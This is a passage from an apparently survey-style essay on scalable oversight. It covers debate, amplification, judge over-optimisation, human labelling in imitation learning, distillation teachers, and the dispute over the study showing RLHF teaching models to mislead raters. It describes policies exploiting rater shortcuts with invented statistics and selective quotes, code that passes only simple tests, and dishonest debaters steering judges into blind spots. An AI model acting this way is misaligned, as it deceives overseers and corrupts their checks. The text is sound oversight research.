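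In this calculation, harder selection always brings some true improvement. Rare but very large errors are enough to cause over-optimisation, in which quality eventually falls. Suppose a judge scores outputs perfectly, except that one in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 20 points to its score. The best-scoring of 100 outputs usually contains no trick, and its true value averages about 2.3 above the mean. With 10,000 outputs, the best-scoring one almost certainly contains the trick, so the judge is effectively choosing among the ten or so outputs that have it, and the true gain falls to about 1.5.

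The assumption of independence is also optimistic. In the CUDA example, the assistant gave up half a point of true value to create an error worth 2.4 points. Training can favour this kind of trade whenever an error is easier to produce than real quality.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for scalable oversight rests on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are poor at finding subtle bugs, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the examples of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which anyone can test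 quickly.

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed grid certifies that a Sudoku has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, which would make checking easier than solving for those problems.

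John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects that this is true almost by definition, since NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample outside NP is a program that eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that his disagreement with Christiano comes from whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate work to others, including AI systems.

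Defenders of the idea reply that an overseer does not have to judge every possible program. If it is unclear whether a submitted program will stop, the overseer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The overseer also does not have to find every flaw alone, as long as someone else can find and demonstrate it. For example, someone who claims that a system has a security hole can prove it by using the hole to break in. Critics answer that most work has no such test, and that jury trials are notoriously unreliable even though a lawyer on each side points out the other's mistakes.

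The defence of sending back everything unclear works best for outputs whose quality can be proved briefly. It keeps the false positive rate low, but it also rejects good work that has no short justification. For example, one successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but there is no comparably short proof that an ordinary program is secure.

A check that counts as "quick" in the definition of NP may also take longer than a rater has. Suppose a 10,000-line program has one bug, and the rater has time to read 500 lines. The rater has a 5% chance of seeing the bug. If a critic names the line, the rater needs to check only that one. But if the critic finds nothing, the rater's confidence in the program depends entirely on how likely the critic was to find and report a bug if there was one.

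### Extending a judge's reach

Several proposals use AI systems to break a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems from the solutions to easier ones. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes one version:

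1. A person answers questions with the help of a model M. Hubinger writes this combination as Amp(M).
2. The developer trains M to imitate the answers of Amp(M).
3. The person answers harder questions with the help of the improved model, and the process repeats.

If the person splits each question into ten, and each round adds another level, an answer depends on 1,000 small questions after three rounds, but no one handles more than ten at a time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei showed that the method can learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks, where the correct way to combine the parts is known.

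*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a related research programme that includes recursive reward modelling. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the developer using this method trains a first agent on human feedback alone, then uses each agent to help people judge its successor. A rater assessing a long report might have one earlier agent check the sources and another check the calculations. Recursive reward modelling differs from amplification in that it trains a model to earn the assisted person's approval rather than to imitate that person.

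Splitting a judgement into parts helps only if the parts are very reliable. If an answer depends on ten sub-judgements that are each 95% reliable, with independent errors, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To reach 95% overall, each sub-judgement would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

Debate needs fewer judgements. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue against each other in short statements while a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. To refute an argument with ten parts, a debater has to attack only the faulty one. The debate can then narrow to that part, then to a piece of it, until the question is small enough for the person to answer.

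*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example of how debate might work. One debater submits a large change to a program. The other says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step that calls a library. The first quotes the library's documentation, and the second replies that the system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

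If such a debate follows one path through five judgements, each 95% reliable, and the errors are independent, the result is correct with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. Debaters may make the errors less independent. If a dishonest debater knows where the judge goes wrong and can steer the debate to any of 20 final questions, the chance that the judge would get at least one of them wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

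Irving and colleagues argued theoretically that debate lets a judge settle harder problems than the judge could check alone. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to NP problems. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with an image classifier as the judge, which saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Debates with human judges have given more mixed results.

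### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters, unlike perfect ones, cannot find every flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has published. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X except itself. The honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is not prime, so at least one of those two statements must be false. But a debater who could say which one was false for any X would be able to factor the number. So the honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

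A judge might not be fooled in this particular case, because the two arguments look so different. Barnes and Christiano were more concerned about ordinary questions, and believed they could construct such arguments for every physics problem they had been using. The debater keeps adding plausible claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is only about 1 in 1,000. But the debater doesn't have to know which claims are false, so questioning the debater may not reveal them.

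Spot checks are more likely to expose a bad argument when it contains many flaws. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 50 at random. If a single flaw is enough to make the argument fail, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 flaws, the judge has over a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish an argument only if it is short enough to search or would fail only with many flaws. They believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that meet neither condition, and that the same difficulty limits amplification.

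Debate can establish less in theory when the debaters have limited ability. Researchers have argued that a judge can then trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may also use random numbers. This makes debate little more useful than asking for a complete written proof. But experts often have good reason to be 90% confident of something they could not prove step by step to a layperson.

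*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which an honest debater with limited computation can still win. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge. For the software example, this means documenting how and why every part of the program works.

### Prover-estimator debate

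Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a protocol that does not require anyone to find the flaw. The debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice splits that subclaim further, and the process continues until a person can judge the question directly.

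Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly predicts its direction, and Bob loses whatever she gains. In each round before the last, his error is the difference between his probability for a claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability for the claim and the person's verdict.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. In the older form of debate, Bob had to find the false one. Here he can say that each has a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

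The main theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that takes not much more computation and keeps her average payoff low unless her answers are usually correct. It also shows that an honest Alice can earn a positive payoff against any Bob if she knows the correct answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The argument that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. An argument that fails if any of its 100 steps fails has ρ = 100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected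 the error.

When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is correct. This avoids false positives but produces more false negatives. Correct answers that depend on a long chain of necessary steps are the most likely to be rejected.

The guarantees are also quantitatively weak. With d levels below the original question, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. If payoffs varied by about one point from debate to debate, distinguishing that average from zero would take on the order of 17 million debates. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. These are worst-case figures, and training could do much better in practice.

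### When the human judge is systematically wrong

The theorem still relies on a person answering the smallest questions correctly. Irving describes amplification and debate as shortcuts for evaluating an enormous computation that consults people at many points. If people are systematically biased, the full computation could give an unsafe answer, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would give the same answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an earlier paper from his team at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and identifies human error as a weak point.

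A follow-up post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), makes the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace the person's answers with his own on any set of questions up to this share. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument holds no matter which answers Bob replaces.

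Bob's set is far too large to write down. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it, question by question, whether it would overrule the person. The developer resets the copy each time to keep its answers consistent, and tests it on random questions to check that it does not overrule too often.

The rule excludes arguments that depend on a few questions. One commenter considered a debate about whether a particular computer program will stop. The relevant questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could overrule them all and stay within his limit.

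The result also depends on which questions the share ε refers to. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer half of their debates into that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong half the time. A developer can see which questions the debaters ask, but still needs gold labels to measure how often people get them wrong. The same commenter asked where these labels would come from, and the reply suggested having larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of questions, or raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little. The second approach finds roughly the largest ε at which the system still makes useful progress, but doesn't measure the true human error rate.

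In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research includes many tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. The accompanying post of the same title adds that debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten checks each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all ten will miss it in one case in ten billion when their errors are independent, but in one case in ten when they share the same blind spot.

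## Experiments with people labelling cases a learner chose

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert can label any state the learner reaches. A similar assumption caused problems for Lang and Baum in 1992, when they tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the algorithm choose which images people labelled.

### Questions people could not answer

The algorithm generated its own images instead of choosing them from a collection. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a typical image as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed. Psychologists have found that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a category ends.

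Angluin and colleagues responded with a theory in which labellers can abstain and the learner may classify the skipped cases either way. This makes sense for a blur, which has no right answer, but less sense for a difficult proof, which is either valid or not even if the labeller can't tell.

The practical response was to ask people to label only real examples, such as characters that somebody had written by hand. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes two ways to do this. One is selective sampling of real examples as they arrive, and the other is ranking a whole collection to pick the most useful ones.

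Real examples can still be ambiguous, and a learner that chooses examples it is unsure about will tend to choose ambiguous ones. Settles illustrates the method with 400 artificial points from two overlapping groups. With 30 labels, a learner that chose points near its estimated boundary reached 90% accuracy, against 70% for one that chose points at random. We can calculate from this set-up that a labeller who sees only a point's position, and always names the more likely group, would be right about 98% of the time on random points but only about 76% of the time on the 30 points nearest the true boundary.

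People may do better than this, because a model can be unsure about cases that a person finds easy. In another of Settles's examples, a learner separated newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it was 81% accurate when it had chosen the posts it was least sure about and 73% accurate when it had chosen posts at random. A post that confuses such a model may be obvious to anyone who follows either sport. But the posts were already labelled, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have found the chosen ones harder.

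Questions that the learner makes up work well when the answers don't come from people. Settles describes a robot that designed experiments on yeast and ran them to get the answers. Its choices cut the cost of materials 100-fold compared with random experiments.

### Labelling a robot's mistakes or demonstrating the task

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* whether people should label what a robot did, as DAgger requires, or demonstrate the task.

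They began with simulations in which a program that knew the best move played the expert. The robot had to reach a goal on a 15-by-15 grid without touching penalty squares. With a simple linear learner, which could not represent the expert's behaviour, labelling the robot's own states gave better results across 100 random grids than learning from recordings, although neither method matched the expert. With a more flexible learner, a decision tree 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate. The two methods also performed similarly when the researchers replaced 30% of the labels with random ones. This fits the later finding by Foster and colleagues that recordings often suffice when the learner can represent the expert's policy.

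Ten students then taught a real robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm away from a cluster of others. They knew about robotics but not about the two methods. Each student first steered the arm through the task 20 times with a game controller, and then taught it in both of these ways:

- In the demonstration condition, the student steered the arm through the task another 40 times.
- In the labelling condition, the robot made 40 attempts of its own, in two rounds of 20. The student watched each attempt at half speed and used a mouse to mark the movement that the robot should have made.

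After 60 runs in total, the policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, and those trained partly on labels succeeded in about 40%.

Laskey and colleagues suspected that the students had trouble giving labels that matched what they would have done. To test this, they asked five of the students to steer the arm through the task five more times and then reproduce their own movements in the labelling interface. The correlation between the labels and the movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, so the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in rotation and 5% in extension.

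These students were labelling runs they had steered themselves, so unfamiliar states cannot explain the mismatch. It more likely arose because the arm never made the movements they marked. While steering, they could see each movement's effect and adjust the next one, but when labelling the video they had to imagine the effect.

Unfamiliar states may have added to the problem. The robot's own attempts took it to places where it needed to back up or change direction sharply, which the students rarely had to do when demonstrating. On held-out data, the policies trained partly on labels had an average error of 3.4 mm in extension, against 2.1 mm for those trained on demonstrations. But the held-out data came from the same people and methods as the training data, so this gap could reflect harder movements, inconsistent labels or both. The pilot had no gold labels for the robot's attempts, so it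 could not separate the two explanations.

### How correct labels can still mislead a learner

Training on the learner's own states can also fail when every label is correct. Laskey and colleagues simulated an object that had to move to a target through a region where it was light. In a second region, which the expert never entered, the object was four times as heavy and needed different steering. The learner could use only one linear rule for both regions. Demonstrations taught it the right rule for the first region. When the expert instead labelled the learner's own runs, some of which strayed into the second region, the rule was fitted to both regions and the learner never matched the expert.

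They also proved that more data will not always fix this. In their example, each run has three moves, and the learner can choose only between always going left and always going right. Going left is better, but the first move to the left slips to the right with a probability of up to 1/4. The expert starts by going left, then goes left twice more if that move succeeds or right twice if it slips.

With a slip probability of 1/4, most labels from a large set of demonstrations are "left", and the learner picks the better policy. But if the learner starts with only a few demonstrations and more than three quarters of them include a slip, most of the labels are "right", so the learner goes right. On every later run, the expert correctly labels the three moves "left, right, right", so "right" keeps its majority however long training continues. The chance of such a start is 25% with one demonstration,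 about 1.6% with five and about 0.04% with ten.

This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the states it collected. A learner that could act differently in different places would avoid the problem, though it might need more data. The example is therefore stronger evidence against simple learners than against human labellers.

### Letting the person take over

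Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that people control a machine well only when they can feel the effects of what they do. In one version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss determines at each moment whether the expert's action or the policy's takes effect. Someone training a car this way will sometimes turn the wheel with no effect. The driver may experience this as lag and start to overcorrect, and the policy then learns from the overcorrections.

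In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the person judges that the car is in danger. The person takes over, steers back to safety and then returns control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries become new training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars in the way. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels from a human driver, and added up to 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the driver's share of control fell from 85% towards 44%. The researchers suspected the driver's labels had got worse, but they didn't measure label quality directly.

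In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the behaviour cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that these tests were too small to be conclusive.

The driver's takeovers also helped to predict where the policy would fail. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the researchers measured how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. They set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these measurements. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often when it started in states with disagreement above the threshold as when it started in states with disagreement below it.

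The method requires a person who can recognise danger quickly, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where people can't. This seriously limits its use in scalable oversight, where the overseer may not notice the policy's mistakes.

Takeovers also change which states the person labels. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, note that methods with human-controlled takeovers tend to perform well, even though a long takeover can carry the robot far from the states its policy would reach alone. Their method records uninterrupted corrections, then generates variations that resemble the policy's errors. Their experiments used a planning program instead of a person, so they did not test how well people would provide those corrections.

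### Correcting each person's habits

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, kept the labelling task and tried to correct the labels afterwards. Their 34 participants watched prerecorded drives in a simulator and turned a steering wheel the way they thought the car should go, although the car did not respond. A path-planning program supplied gold labels for 12 drives.

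The MIND MELD system learned a short numerical description of each person's habits and used it to adjust that person's labels. On a drive held out from training, the adjustment improved the labels by 63%, measured against the planner's. The descriptions correlated strongly with whether people turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and too early or too late. They did not correlate significantly with driving or video game experience.

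Much of the error was therefore systematic, and MIND MELD could reduce it where more labels from the same person would not. But the correction needs gold labels for some tasks and assumes that a person's habits stay the same on new tasks. It also can't supply knowledge that the person lacks. Schrum and colleagues left training a policy on the corrected labels to later work.

### Teacher models that continue a student's text

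On-policy distillation is the counterpart of DAgger for language models. One model, the student, writes an answer. At each token (a word or part of a word), a second model, the teacher, receives the student's text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Fatigue and difficulty using a steering wheel can affect human labellers but not the teacher, so these experiments can isolate the effect of the student's text.

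Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured how well two teachers could finish competition mathematics problems that a student had started. They then retrained each teacher to continue from students' partial solutions, rewarding it only when the final answer was correct. The table gives the share of problems answered correctly.

| Teacher | Share of the student's solution supplied | Original teacher | Retrained teacher |
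|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 90% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The retrained Qwen3-4B was worse at solving problems from scratch but much better at continuing the student's work. It was also a better teacher. After distillation, its student averaged 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for a student of the original model. With the DeepSeek teacher, ordinary distillation raised the student's average by only 0.6 points, while distillation from the retrained teacher raised it by 3.7. Practice on the learner's outputs, with corrections, can evidently restore some of a labeller's reliability, though here the corrections came from an answer key.

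The original teachers' losses may come from unfamiliar text or from mistakes in the text that are hard to recover from. Before distillation, Qwen3-4B's student solved only about 12% of the problems on its own, so most of its partial solutions were heading for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test the teachers on the teachers' own partial solutions, and they acknowledge that the length of the text could also have contributed.

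*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared student attempts that ended in right and wrong answers. On the wrong ones, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as it received more of the student's text. The researchers therefore trained on the whole answer when the student succeeded, but only on an early part when it failed. Their choice suggests that mistakes in the student's text do more harm than its unfamiliar style.

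*Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the most dramatic figures, but it uses a stricter measure. The teacher was the student model with extra information. On two tasks, it predicted the next token of a reference answer correctly 78.0% and 80.4% of the time. These figures fell to 3.0% and 6.5% when it received the student's text instead of the reference text. The paper still compared each prediction with the token at the same position in the reference answer, so if the student had added one word near the beginning, a sensible continuation could count as wrong at every later position. The measure therefore probably exaggerates the drop in accuracy.

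A teacher can also get worse at telling good text from bad. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) studied a customer-service task in which a student with 4 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 30 billion. As the student's response grew longer, the teacher assigned higher probabilities to the student's own tokens, and its scores became worse at separating correct continuations from incorrect ones. The early part of a response therefore gave the most useful signal. Scoring a student's text is closer to oversight than finishing a problem is, since an overseer who accepts an early mistake may find everything that follows plausible.

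### Whether the teacher's signal points towards success

A teacher model that can finish a problem may still give a student model a poor training signal for the next token. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*. At points where a student's answer could branch, they sampled many completions to estimate how often each next token led the student to a right answer. They then compared the change the teacher's signal would cause with the change that would most improve the student's chance of success. A score of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

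On reading-comprehension questions, the average score was only about 0.03, and individual scores varied greatly. Many disagreements between teacher and student were about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". More capable teachers did not always give better advice. For the smallest student, a teacher with 14 billion parameters scored 0.016 on average and one with 4 billion scored 0.018, a difference well within the margin of error.

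The scores were higher when the student's attempt was failing. For the smallest student, they averaged 0.044 on wrong attempts and 0.011 on correct ones. This is compatible with the finding that teachers struggle to finish wrong attempts, because the two experiments measured different things. A teacher may seldom be able to complete a failing solution and still help the student improve it, while a student that is already succeeding has less to gain from advice. The measure also depends on what the student can do next, so even a brilliant step counts as bad advice if the student cannot follow it up.

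### Choosing between relevant and reliable cases

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, express the problem as a trade-off. They compare the training loss with an ideal loss, which scores the student against perfect advice in the situations it actually meets. At each step t, the two differ by at most

2B × TV(t) + E(t)

where B is the largest possible loss at one step, TV(t) measures how far the training situations differ from those the student meets (0 if they are the same, 1 if they have nothing in common), and E(t) is the average error caused by using the teacher's advice instead of perfect advice. Training on the student's own situations makes TV(t) zero but may increase E(t). Training on the teacher's situations tends to do the reverse.

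One distillation method takes situations recorded from the teacher's runs, lets the student act at one step, and trains mostly on early steps, where the student is less likely to have diverged from the teacher. It performed about as well as ordinary on-policy distillation on search tasks, where the teacher remained reliable in the student's situations. On mathematics, it did better when the gap in ability between teacher and student was wide, so the student's own situations are not always the best ones to train on.

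A developer could instead use the teacher only where it is reliable, but would need a way to tell where that is. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a teacher's confidence did not consistently predict its reliability across the code and mathematics tasks tested. One method has the teacher attempt each problem first and uses its advice only if it does well enough, but setting that threshold too high hurt performance.

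In most of these experiments the teacher was better at solving problems than the student, so its failures on student text did not come from a general lack of ability. Overseeing a more capable policy reverses the roles. *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on a set of mathematics problems. Working alone, the teacher solved 85.8% of them and the student 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as it received more of the student's solution, but the student's rose as it received more of the teacher's. A stronger model's work can therefore help a weaker one reach the right answer, though most of that work was leading to a right answer anyway. An overseer would also have to notice the roughly one in seven solutions that the teacher got wrong, and finishing a solution does not test that skill.

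## Experiments with unaided raters as the policy is trained

In RLHF, a rater only has to judge whether the policy's work is right, while a teacher in distillation has to continue it. Training the policy might still make its work harder to judge. Two studies from 2024 tested this directly by showing people outputs from before and after training and comparing their verdicts with gold labels. The raters worked alone and under time limits. Later researchers have disputed the first study and built on the second.

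### Raters before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The gold labels came from three to five readers with no time limit. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

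During training, a substitute for human judgement supplied the reward. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different raters' verdicts and 0.49 between the raters' verdicts and true correctness.

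Human raters gave the final verdicts. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had first hired 45 readers and 20 students, but dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything. The remaining raters earned more for correct verdicts, didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice.

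| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance, so a majority vote might not have helped.

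Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. The raters didn't try less hard either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of readers with the first reward model, 76% with the second, and 90% of programmers. But with only ten programmers, the evidence for a rise in that task was borderline (p = 0.049).

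Training changed the model's wrong outputs. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations fitted the answer better. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, a more complicated structure, and fewer of the errors that raters looked for first. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the one written after passed 32.6%. The rater could follow the first program and saw that it had missed a condition. The rater couldn't follow the second program, so they wrote three tests for it, and it passed all three.

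As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the outputs misleading.

They also tested whether a detector that reads a model's internal activations could catch what the raters missed. It had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. But it did little better than guessing on the programs from ordinary-looking RLHF.

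### The challenge to the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this work. When they reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, they found the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But they noticed that each trained policy chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

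They traced this to the training code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story, only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. The policy therefore had little chance of learning which answer was right, and the reward models had no way to check but could still reward arguments that sounded convincing.

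Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up for one of the two reward models, the one trained on Chatbot Arena. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

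In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the main faults were back. The switch to Llama 3.1 or the new prompts must have made that difference, but Chandna and colleagues did not test which. In their summary, they attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

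In their reply, Wen and colleagues said the reward models' flaws were part of the design. People with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article simulates their position. They added that the human judges in the earlier study that supplied the ratings had not seen the full story either, and that popular training software often cuts long inputs. Chandna and colleagues answered that those earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations. They also objected that the paper never mentions these limits and presents its method as standard RLHF. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs, which don't include the story, but doesn't explain the omission.

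The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Raters often lack the time to read everything, but a developer has no reason to hide most of a story from a model that has to answer questions about it.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, had already used the result as an example of what normal training does. It cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness as evidence that RLHF can push a model into a persuasive but unreliable style. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

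### What the human results still support

The coding faults do not invalidate the finding that readers with access to the whole passage accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. But the policy could learn to be persuasive and had almost no way to learn to be right, so the experiment is a poor model of RLHF on ordinary reading questions. It is closer to the case that worries safety researchers, in which neither the reward nor the policy's information is enough to determine the right answer.

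Since nobody repeated the human study after the repair, it is unknown how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. The false positive rate may have risen even as accuracy improved. Still, higher accuracy leaves fewer errors for readers to miss. Readers who accept 46.7% of wrong answers, the rate in the original study, would accept about 24 wrong answers per hundred outputs at 49% accuracy. At 72% accuracy, only 28 outputs per hundred are wrong, so readers would accept more than 24 of them only if the false positive rate exceeded about 85%.

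The programming result has smaller problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. The reward still carried information about whether a program worked. The result also has a plausible mechanism. If raters tend to run a few simple tests, and the reward reproduces that habit, training selects programs that pass simple tests, whether or not they would pass harder ones. The main reservations are that there were few raters and that the reward was a fixed rule modelled on them, not a reward model trained on their verdicts.

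The policy was not more capable than its overseers in either task. The reading model did about as well as chance when choosing between two answers, and people with unlimited time had already found the correct answers. The raters were short of time, and the policy learned during training to exploit the shortcuts they took.

### What raters notice first

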